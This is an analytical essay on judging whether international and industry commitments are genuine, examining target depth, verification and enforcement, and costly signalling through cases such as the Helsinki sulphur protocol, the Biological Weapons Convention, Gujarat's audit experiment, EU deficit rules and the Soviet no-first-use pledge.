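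Many parties seem to have been on course to meet the target before they signed. Benveniste and colleagues recount that most West European governments had committed to large reductions by 1983, before negotiations on the protocol began. France joined the call for cuts after calculating that its nuclear programme would deliver them. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. The signatories met the target, but since countries chose whether to join, those that did might have met it without a protocol.

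Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to correct for this self-selection. They found that countries that ratified the protocol had cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

Other estimates depend heavily on method. Aakvik and Tjøtta's 2007 working paper, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to compare changes in emissions between countries that had ratified and those that had not. It estimated an effect of around 3 per cent a year. The version published in 2011 gave each country its own curved trend, counted only departures from that trend, and found no significant effect.

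Isaksen objects that such a trend can absorb a treaty's effect, because a steady fall in emissions caused by the treaty may be counted as one that would have happened anyway. She instead built a "synthetic" comparison for each party, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had followed a similar path beforehand. With 1980 as the starting date, the parties' emissions were 23 per cent below the comparison after five years and 22 per cent below after ten. When she started in 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and insignificant.

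She prefers 1980 because the 1979 convention was aimed mainly at sulphur and governments may have acted in anticipation. She also acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may simply have been more inclined to ratify. Her figures don't show which explanation is right, but the timing matters more for judging the depth of the commitment. The whole gap had opened by about 1985, when governments signed, and it did not widen afterwards. The earlier talks may have persuaded governments to cut emissions, or governments may have written down what they were already doing. In both cases the agreement they signed seems to have had little further effect, unless emissions would have risen again without it.

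More careful targets don't guarantee depth either. A simulation by Finus and Tjøtta, which Isaksen summarises, found that the tailored limits of 1994 were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest. However, Isaksen estimates that the smog protocol, which let countries choose their baselines, left emissions 15 per cent below the comparison after five years and 20 per cent below after ten. She measures from only a year before the signing, so early cuts are a less likely explanation. A flexible baseline is a reason to check a target's depth, but it does not prove that the target is empty.

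### The test and its grades

For each party's own duty, the assessor should ask whether two informed observers would agree that the party had met it, and whether meeting it requires doing more than the party would have done anyway.

At the time of signing, the assessor can answer the second part by extending the trend of the previous ten years to the deadline, allowing for laws already passed, and comparing the result with the party's own forecasts. Repeating the calculation from a different starting year shows how much the result depends on that choice. A vague target or an easy baseline can make a promise undemanding on its own, so the assessor bases the grade on the worse of the two answers.

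- **Clear:** observers would agree, and the duty goes well beyond what the trend and existing laws would deliver. In the worked example, a 30 per cent cut from this year's level earns this grade. A standard can earn it too, if a named body must make it precise in time for the parties to act and the result is likely to demand a real change.
- **Mixed:** the duty is exact but its depth is in serious doubt, as with the Helsinki Protocol, or only part of it is exact, as with Aichi Target 11. A standard that has an authorised interpreter but no date also belongs here.
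- **Warning:** no outcome would count as a breach and nobody has the task of making the words precise, or the party would meet the target without changing anything. The promise to "combat desertification" gets this grade for the first reason, and the 30 per cent cut from a peak year gets it for the second.

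## Missing verification and enforcement

A government can sign a precise, demanding commitment with a near deadline and still break it. Its compliance may depend on whether others can detect a breach (verification) and what happens if they do (enforcement).

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a choice in which people weigh what they would gain against the punishment they expect. By the same reasoning, a party to an agreement that considers only its own costs and benefits will comply if

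p × F > g

p is the chance that others detect a breach, F is the party's loss from the penalty, and g is its gain from the breach. For example, if a country would save $10 million by ignoring a pollution limit, g is $10 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | $15 million | Yes |
| 10% | $30 million | $3 million | No |
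| 10% | $150 million | $15 million | Yes |
| 0% | $1 billion | $0 | No |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | No |

Deterrence depends on the chance of detecting a violation multiplied by the size of the penalty. If either is zero, a treaty does not deter violations, even if it has a billion-dollar fine or perfect inspectors.

The formula assumes that detected breaches are punished, but often they are not. If inspectors catch half of all breaches and a committee punishes one in ten of those, a breach has a 5 per cent chance of being penalised, and the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter a breach of the $10 million limit. However, F includes more than official fines, because a country that breaches can also lose trade, cheap credit or the cooperation of its neighbours.

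Checks and penalties should be missing more often from shadow solutions than from genuine commitments, because sincere parties have less to fear from them. Suppose the penalty for cheating is $30 million, and inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse one honest party in a hundred. A party that plans to cheat then expects to lose $15 million by accepting the system, while a party that plans to comply expects to lose $300,000. The honest party also benefits from learning whether the others are complying.

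Some agreements need neither checks nor penalties. Countries that agree on a radio frequency for distress calls at sea gain nothing by using a different one, so g is zero or less. Promises about grave long-term problems are rarely like this, because the parties must give something up mainly for the benefit of others.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

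The Soviet Union, one of those five, signed the convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

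Both factors in the formula were close to zero for the Soviet Union, because outsiders had no right to inspect the institutes and the Soviet government could have vetoed any penalty. The convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the country's offensive programme in 1969.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Their first objection deserves some weight, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before visitors arrive. If inspections are very unlikely to detect violations, they may do harm by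 making a cheat appear compliant. But the United States was objecting to a particular design, and members have not agreed on another in the 25 years since.

Talks resumed in a working group that members set up in 2022. The United Nations describes the group's task as developing measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. When it met in August 2026, it had ten working days left to finish its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. On the second morning, the chair said 90.6 per cent of the text was agreed. That figure overstates progress, because agreement on each part lapses if members do not agree on the whole. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest disputes,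 including the role of consensus in whatever the group creates. The United States questioned references to legally binding measures in the passages on verification, and Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions.

Russia nevertheless says it wants inspections. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, listed a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism among Russia's main priorities, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. The working group's next session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider its report in 2027. The chair has warned that measures that only start another process may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032.

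Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people had feared, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. It may have strengthened an existing revulsion against such weapons. But generals also had doubts about weapons that are slow and hard to aim, so nobody can say how much of the restraint came from the treaty. The treaty also did not stop the Soviet Union from violating it.

Negotiators can sometimes make violations more likely to be detected by choosing a duty that is easier to check. In *Regime Design Matters*, Ronald Mitchell (1994) compared two rules against oil pollution by tankers. One limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and crews often ignored it. The other required separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and a ship without them had trouble getting the certificates it needed to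 trade. Nearly all the tankers that had to fit the equipment did so, although it was expensive and saved their owners nothing.

### Who pays the auditor

An outside verifier may have little independence if it is hired by the party it checks. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

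Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits and may do for audits of their AI models.

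An auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports, but lost.

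The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits and randomly assigned about half to a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
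- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with actual emissions. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where they would satisfy the law without attracting attention.

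Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, where the plant wasn't paying them, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of it, and the effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

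The pattern of cuts supports the deterrence condition. The new audits raised p for every plant, but F depended on how dirty a plant was. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in which a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, and in over 70 per cent of cases in which a plant emitted more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit, which were unlikely to be punished even if reported honestly, mostly kept polluting as before. The estimates for plants at each level of pollution are too imprecise to be conclusive, and the dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest cuts available. Still, better information seems to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where it led to punishment.

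The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The trial also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. Stricter checking doesn't always work this well. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of research on workplace safety, found that enforcement had fairly consistent but small effects, and none in the only straightforward randomised trial, in Ontario.

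### Fines that ministers do not impose

The European Union's deficit rules have reasonably good checks and substantial penalties on paper. Member governments commit to keeping annual deficits within 3 per cent of national income. If one exceeds the limit and fails to correct it, the member states' finance ministers can impose sanctions, including fines for countries that use the euro.

The EU's checks on national accounts were not always good. In 2009 the Greek government told the EU to expect a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP, and the final figure was above 15 per cent. The following year the EU gave its statistical office, Eurostat, powers to audit national accounts. The EU has since fined two governments over false figures. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 for misreporting in the Valencia region, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for debts that officials in Salzburg had concealed.

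No government has paid a fine for the deficit itself. In November 2003, when France and Germany were over the limit for a second year, the European Commission recommended the next step toward sanctions, but the ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's Court of Justice annulled their decision in 2004, and in 2005 the governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions. After the debt crisis they tried to make fines harder to block by letting a fine proposed by the Commission stand unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. The first real test came in 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action. This exposed them to fines of up to 0.2 per cent of national income, about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers agreed.

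A 2024 reform cut the standard fine to at most 0.05 per cent of national income every six months, on the theory that ministers would be more willing to impose a small one. That July the EU opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, but none had led to a fine by the end of 2025. The smaller fine would deter little by itself. A country that exceeded the limit by 2 percentage points would pay 0.1 per cent of its income each year, or 5 per cent of its excess borrowing.

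Ministers who judge a colleague's budget know that their own may be next, so they have a reason to be lenient. A fine also increases the deficit, which gives them a respectable excuse not to impose one.

The rules may still have had some effect. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) found that the deficit limit drew governments toward it and made very large deficits less common. Voters and lenders can react to published figures even when ministers do nothing. Reliable verification therefore has some value even without enforcement, but a government willing to accept the embarrassment can exceed the limit for years.

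### Responsible Care

Industry codes often lack both checks and penalties. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the main trade association had to accept codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. They reported their own progress, and the association relied on peer pressure to get lagging members to comply.

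Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared each firm's toxic emissions with those of others in the same line of business, using a public register that covered both members and non-members of the industry's self-regulation program. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

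Joining demands little of a firm when nobody checks its performance, and a dirty firm gains more from appearing responsible than a clean one does. That explains who joined, but it doesn't show that membership made any firm worse, because firms that were already slow to improve may have been more likely to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later addressed this problem more directly in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They used the characteristics of other firms in the sector to predict which firms would join for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. They estimated that from 1988 to 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

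However, the same researchers found that membership greatly reduced industrial accidents. The difference makes sense in terms of g. An explosion destroys a firm's equipment and injures its workers, so the firm may follow good safety advice without supervision, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Firms can therefore get useful advice from a self-policed code even if it fails to restrain them.

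The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, later made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership. This improves on self-reporting, but the Gujarat trial gives reason for caution because the companies hire the certifiers. The certifiers also assess whether a firm has a suitable management system, not whether its emissions have fallen. The public register remains a stronger check on results, because anyone can use it to compare members with their competitors.

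### Do states need punishment or help?

In *On Compliance*, the international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) disagreed with this emphasis on penalties. They argued that states keep most of their promises most of the time because they negotiate treaties in their own interests, their officials get used to following the rules, and constantly reconsidering whether to comply would take too many resources. They thought that when states do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or trained staff, and the time that large changes take. Penalties do not provide the laboratories a government can't afford. Chayes and Chayes recommended clearer terms, open reporting, and technical and financial help. They also pointed out that treaties seldom authorise sanctions and that states seldom use those that exist.

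George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. A treaty that requires more gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a larger expected penalty.

Suppose cutting a pollutant costs a country $50 million per percentage point. If a treaty requires 2 points more than the country would have cut anyway, the country can save $100 million by cheating. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $400 million to deter it. If the treaty requires 20 extra points, cheating saves $1 billion and the penalty must exceed $4 billion. Good compliance with the first treaty is weak evidence of how states would treat the second.

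The history of striped bass on the American Atlantic coast fits this reply. After catches collapsed in the 1970s, a commission of coastal states recommended stricter limits in 1981, but the states adopted them unevenly. In 1984 Congress let the federal government close the bass fishery in any state that did not follow the commission's plan. The states then complied, and the commission declared the stock recovered in 1995. Good spawning years helped the fish, but they can't explain why the states changed their regulations.

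The two positions best fit different failures. A lack of staff may well explain why a poor country submits its emissions data late, but it can't explain why France and Germany exceeded a deficit limit they had helped to write, or why the Soviet Union built a secret weapons programme. Both sides can cite the Montreal Protocol, because it combines a procedure for helping parties that fall behind with restrictions on trade.

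### Evidence from 53 treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) conducted the broadest test so far in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies that had tried to measure what treaties achieved. Only 82, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect on average, and some may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests one reason is that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit when they face few consequences for breaking them.

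Among treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared those with and without each of four mechanisms: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, defined it in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The researchers had planned the comparison in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not single out enforcement after seeing the results.

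The analysis favours Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. If states mostly comply with treaties and the treaties mostly change nothing, many treaties must be shallow. Mechanisms that expose a breach without punishing it also did not help on their own, whereas Chayes and Chayes would have expected more from transparency. But money and technical help were a large part of their proposal, and the analysis did not compare treaties that offered such help with those that didn't. An average effect of zero can also include cases of plain non-compliance with demanding treaties, particularly on human rights, as when a government tortures prisoners after promising not to.

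Trade treaties are a difficulty for the argument that treaties need enforcement, since Poirier reports that they worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. Reciprocity may explain this. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange concessions. Each therefore has a direct interest in the other's compliance. An exporter soon notices a new tariff, and its government can respond with one of its own. In the formula, p is high and the exchange itself supplies F. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. A later study, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, gives some support to the positive result for trade. It pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor and found a positive average effect, although individual estimates varied widely.

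The evidence for the finding about enforcement is limited in several ways. The 53 treaties are a small sample of more than 250,000, and researchers tend to study famous treaties with good data. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of error. A 1 per cent improvement with a margin of 0.25 points therefore scores 4, while a 10 per cent improvement with a margin of 5 points scores 2. This makes the z-statistic a better measure of how confidently studies detected an effect than of how large the effect was.

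The researchers also found larger effects when studies measured a treaty from the date it was signed rather than the date it took legal force. Poirier takes this as a sign that the negotiations themselves may change behavior. If so, legal penalties can't fully explain the effects. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, as many parties to the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur seem to have done.

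The most serious problem is that governments choose which treaties will have penalties. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to act, in which case enforcement clauses would accompany success without causing it. This is a weakness for a negotiator who wants to know whether adding a penalty would make a treaty work, but it matters less for an indicator, which only needs to be more common among genuine commitments than among shadow solutions. Governments may also accept harsh penalties for breaking promises they can't fail to keep, so an assessor still has to check separately how much the target demands.

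### The test and its grades

Verification requires that someone whom the promiser neither chose nor pays can establish the facts without the promiser's permission. Much apparent oversight fails the last condition. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, governments assess their own readiness for epidemics, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question those reports because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations are voluntary, so a government that expects a bad result can decline one.

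Enforcement requires that a proven breach lead to a consequence that outweighs the gain and that the promiser and its allies cannot easily block. The consequence may be a fine, a closure, or the loss of something that other parties provide in return. An assessor should check how the penalty has been applied as well as how it is written. If it has never been used, it may be deterring breaches, or the promise may be so easy to keep that nobody needs to break it. If parties have openly broken the promise and escaped the penalty, as with the EU's deficit limit, the penalty counts for little.

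A failure on verification is more serious than a failure on enforcement, and the grades reflect this. Nobody can punish a breach they don't know about, but voters, lenders or other governments may act on a published finding even if the text doesn't provide for it.

- **Clear:** the answer to both questions is yes. The Atlantic bass rules earn this grade after 1984, as do the reformed Gujarat audits for the dirtiest plants. An agreement without a formal penalty can also earn it if breaches are easy to see and the other parties have shown that they will withdraw benefits in response.
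- **Mixed:** outsiders can establish the facts, but the consequence is small, optional or seldom used. The EU's deficit rules belong here. So do the reformed Gujarat audits for plants slightly over the limit, which the regulator rarely punished severely.
- **Warning:** nobody independent can establish the facts without the promiser's consent, whatever penalty the text threatens. The Biological Weapons Convention and the original Responsible Care codes get this grade. So do Gujarat's original audits, although the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

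## Promises that cost nothing to make

When a government signs a treaty with inspections and heavy fines, outsiders have some reason to believe it, because a government that planned to cheat would have hesitated to sign. A declaration with neither gives them no such reason. The test is whether an insincere party could have made the same promise as easily as a sincere one.

### When a promise separates sincere parties from insincere ones

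The reasoning comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which analyzes hiring when employers cannot tell how able applicants are. A degree can help employers identify able applicants even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying so hard that a higher wage isn't worth the effort. If anyone could get the degree in a week, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from it.

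A government that makes a promise also gains something if people believe it, such as votes, investment or relief from outside pressure. Call that benefit B. The promise separates the two types of government if

cost to a sincere party < B < cost to an insincere party

| Benefit of being believed | Cost to a sincere party | Cost to an insincere party | Who promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 15 | Only the sincere |
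| 10 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | Both |

If a promise brings a benefit of 10 and costs a sincere party 6 and an insincere one 15, the sincere party gains 4 by making it and the insincere one would lose 5, so only sincere parties promise. If it costs each of them 1, both gain 9 and both promise. If it costs each of them 12, neither promises, so a high cost alone does not separate them either. In the last row the costs are again 6 and 15, but public approval is worth twice as much, so insincere parties promise too. Observers may therefore learn less from a promise made at a televised summit than from the same promise made in a committee room.

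Scepticism doesn't stop governments from making promises that cost them little. Suppose observers know that three in ten governments are sincere, but not which ones, so they give every promise three-tenths of the credit they would give a sincere one. The benefit of making a promise then falls from 10 to 3, which still exceeds the cost of 1.

### Costs paid now and costs of breaking a promise

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by taking on a cost immediately, such as by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by creating a cost that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters.

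A sunk cost distinguishes sincere parties from insincere ones only if it is less of a burden to sincere parties, or if they have more to gain from being believed. A lavish signing ceremony costs both the same amount. Flooding a coal mine is different, because a government that intends to give up coal loses little by it, while one that hopes to reopen the mine loses a great deal.

Tied hands favour the sincere almost automatically, because a sincere party is much less likely to have to pay. Under the $30 million penalty in the previous section, a party that planned to cheat expected to lose $15 million and an honest one $300,000. If being believed is worth $10 million, only the honest party signs. Penalties therefore screen out some insincere parties before any breach occurs.

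In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested both methods and two variants in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high. The participants knew the costs, but an outsider reading a treaty has to estimate them.

### Does a treaty constrain its members or select them?

The best-known test of this question in treaty research concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, so if an importer needs dollars to pay a foreign supplier, the government must let the importer get them. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither directly rewards countries that accept nor punishes those that refuse.

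Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used data on 133 IMF members to compare countries that had committed not to restrict payments with countries that had not. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87 per cent chance of imposing restrictions without the commitment and a 69 per cent chance with it. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last restricted payments, and had almost vanished after six. She concluded that the commitment constrained governments because traders and investors would think less of a government that broke it.

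von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and offered another explanation. The IMF usually urged a country to accept the article only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Countries that signed may therefore have been those that already meant to keep payments free, the same self-selection that makes the sulphur protocol's effect so hard to measure.

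The timing supports her argument. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the drop began about four years before they signed. In those four years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. They were least likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed, and somewhat more likely afterwards.

Some reasons for signing, such as a finance minister's new belief in free markets, don't appear in any dataset. Von Stein estimated one equation for the decision to sign and separate equations for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories, allowing unmeasured influences on signing and restricting to be correlated. In this model, the commitment made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 per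 cent of the effect a standard model would attribute to the treaty, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) rejected this view in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that the governments that sign a treaty are those that expect to comply, but that signing makes them try harder because their reputation is at stake. Governments may also clean up in advance because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty deserves credit for part of the improvement before signing.

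They also found that von Stein's equation for signing included a variable that was nonzero only for countries that had already signed. This variable predicted signing almost perfectly, so the method could not produce valid estimates. When they kept her other choices, the estimated first-year effect was 9.8 points with her correction for selection and 13.7 without it. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other decisions, especially how each accounted for the passage of time.

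Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with countries that did not but were similar in past restrictions, trade, income and other measures. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. Matching also can't account for unmeasured differences between countries, which was von Stein's original concern.

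How much the article constrained signatories remains unsettled, but both sides agree that signatories were not a random sample. Most governments that didn't intend to comply stayed out, because joining meant giving up controls they wanted. This did not keep out every violator, since the Dominican Republic, already a party to the article in 1967, restricted payments every year from then until 1997.

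An assessor gets evidence of sincerity from a treaty that selects its members in this way, but still has to check its depth separately.

### Human rights treaties

Ratifying a United Nations human rights treaty usually requires much less of a government. It submits reports to a committee of experts that cannot compel it to do anything, and it doesn't have to improve its record before it joins. The theory predicts that repressive governments will then join about as readily as others. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, sets out to explain why governments with very bad records do ratify at rates similar to those with good ones. If so, ratification alone is very weak evidence of how a country treats its prisoners.

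Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined what happened after 153 countries ratified human rights treaties, using data from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of six core treaties each country had ratified, including those on torture and on civil and political rights. They graded each country's repression every year on a five-point scale covering murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. Their model controlled for wealth, trade, democracy, population and the previous year's repression.

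Countries that had ratified more treaties were more repressive. An average democracy with typical links to international campaign groups had a predicted 18 per cent chance of widespread repression if it had ratified none of the six treaties, and a 30 per cent chance if it had ratified all of them. Guatemala ratified its first treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

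The evidence that treaties do no good is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The negative association shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for differences between years. They suggest that ratification can shield a government from criticism, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a treaty failing to stop a government that was already getting worse.

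The reports used to measure abuse may also have changed. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked 15 countries and found no sign that the State Department wrote more about torture after a country ratified the torture convention. That check doesn't rule out a general rise in standards, in which monitors condemn conduct in 1999 that they would have overlooked in 1976. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss built a measure that allows for such a rise, and found that the link between ratifying the torture convention and human rights turned from negative to positive. His result weakens the claim that ratification makes governments worse, but ratification still isn't a good signal of commitment, since governments that torture can sign with few consequences.

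### The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

An empty promise is most dangerous when another government might rely on it for its survival. On 15 June 1982, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev pledging that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union gained considerably from its June 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Three days earlier, about a million people had marched in New York against the arms race. NATO could not easily match the pledge, because it relied on the threat of nuclear first use to deter an invasion by the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. The pledge required almost nothing of Moscow. It didn't have to move a missile, and no outsider could inspect its war plans.

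After German unification in 1990, Western officials obtained the East German army's records. These showed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had planned early nuclear strikes in Germany, even while NATO was still fighting with conventional weapons. The records do not prove that Brezhnev was lying. Many describe exercises, which armies hold for contingencies they hope to avoid. The most famous document, a map that Poland released in 2005, dates from 1979, before the pledge, and shows the strikes as retaliation for a NATO attack. Retired Soviet staff officers later told American interviewers that planning had shifted towards a longer conventional phase.

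When the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, outsiders could not have known whether it meant to keep its word. The pledge didn't help them tell, because a government that planned to strike first would have made it too. Russia dropped the pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993. By then its conventional forces had collapsed, and keeping the promise would have meant a real sacrifice.

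Changes to the forces themselves would have been more informative:

- Withdrawing nuclear artillery and short-range missiles from units near the front, where commanders would be under pressure to fire them early or lose them.
- Storing warheads away from their launchers, so that preparations for a first strike would take longer and be easier to see.
- Relying less on large, accurate land-based missiles, which are useful for destroying an enemy's missiles before launch, and more on submarines, which can survive an attack and retaliate.

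Each of these measures would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government that wanted the option of striking first than for one that didn't. Even a sincere government would give something up, because it has to worry that an enemy will destroy its stored warheads before it can use them. Other governments would also need some way to see the change.

Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this sort in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to assault across rivers. An army that meant only to defend itself could spare the river-crossing equipment that an advance to the Rhine would require.

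China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades outsiders found this somewhat credible because China had a small arsenal and was thought to keep its warheads separate from its missiles. Analysts now believe it mounts some warheads in peacetime, so the same promise is backed by less restraint than it used to be.

### When cheap promises become binding

The strongest objection to this indicator is that a promise made easily can later constrain its maker. A government may sign a pledge for show, but campaigners can then quote it, courts can apply it, or voters can punish the government for hypocrisy. Political scientists call this entrapment. If it happened often, an assessor who dismissed promises because they were easy to make would discard some that later changed policy.

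The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the usual example. Soviet leaders wanted the 35 signatories to recognise Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange they accepted clauses on human rights that they had little intention of honouring. Dissidents took the text literally. A group formed in Moscow in 1976 to report violations, and the Czechoslovak manifesto Charter 77 cited the act. Western governments raised the cases of prisoners at follow-up meetings. Daniel Thomas, in a study cited by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, argues that activists turned this empty commitment into political change. The change came slowly, however. The authorities imprisoned most of the Moscow group's leading members, and it disbanded in 1982.

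Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. They read this as evidence that campaigners use treaty norms to pressure governments. Their model supports only part of that claim, because it estimates the effect of these memberships separately from the effect of ratification and does not test whether campaigners achieve more in countries that have ratified. The researchers expect the pressure to work whether or not a government has ratified.

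Beth Simmons's later book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), is better evidence on when ratification matters. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, while those in stable autocracies cannot safely demand them. In the countries in between, people have something to gain and some chance of getting it, and independent courts improve that chance.

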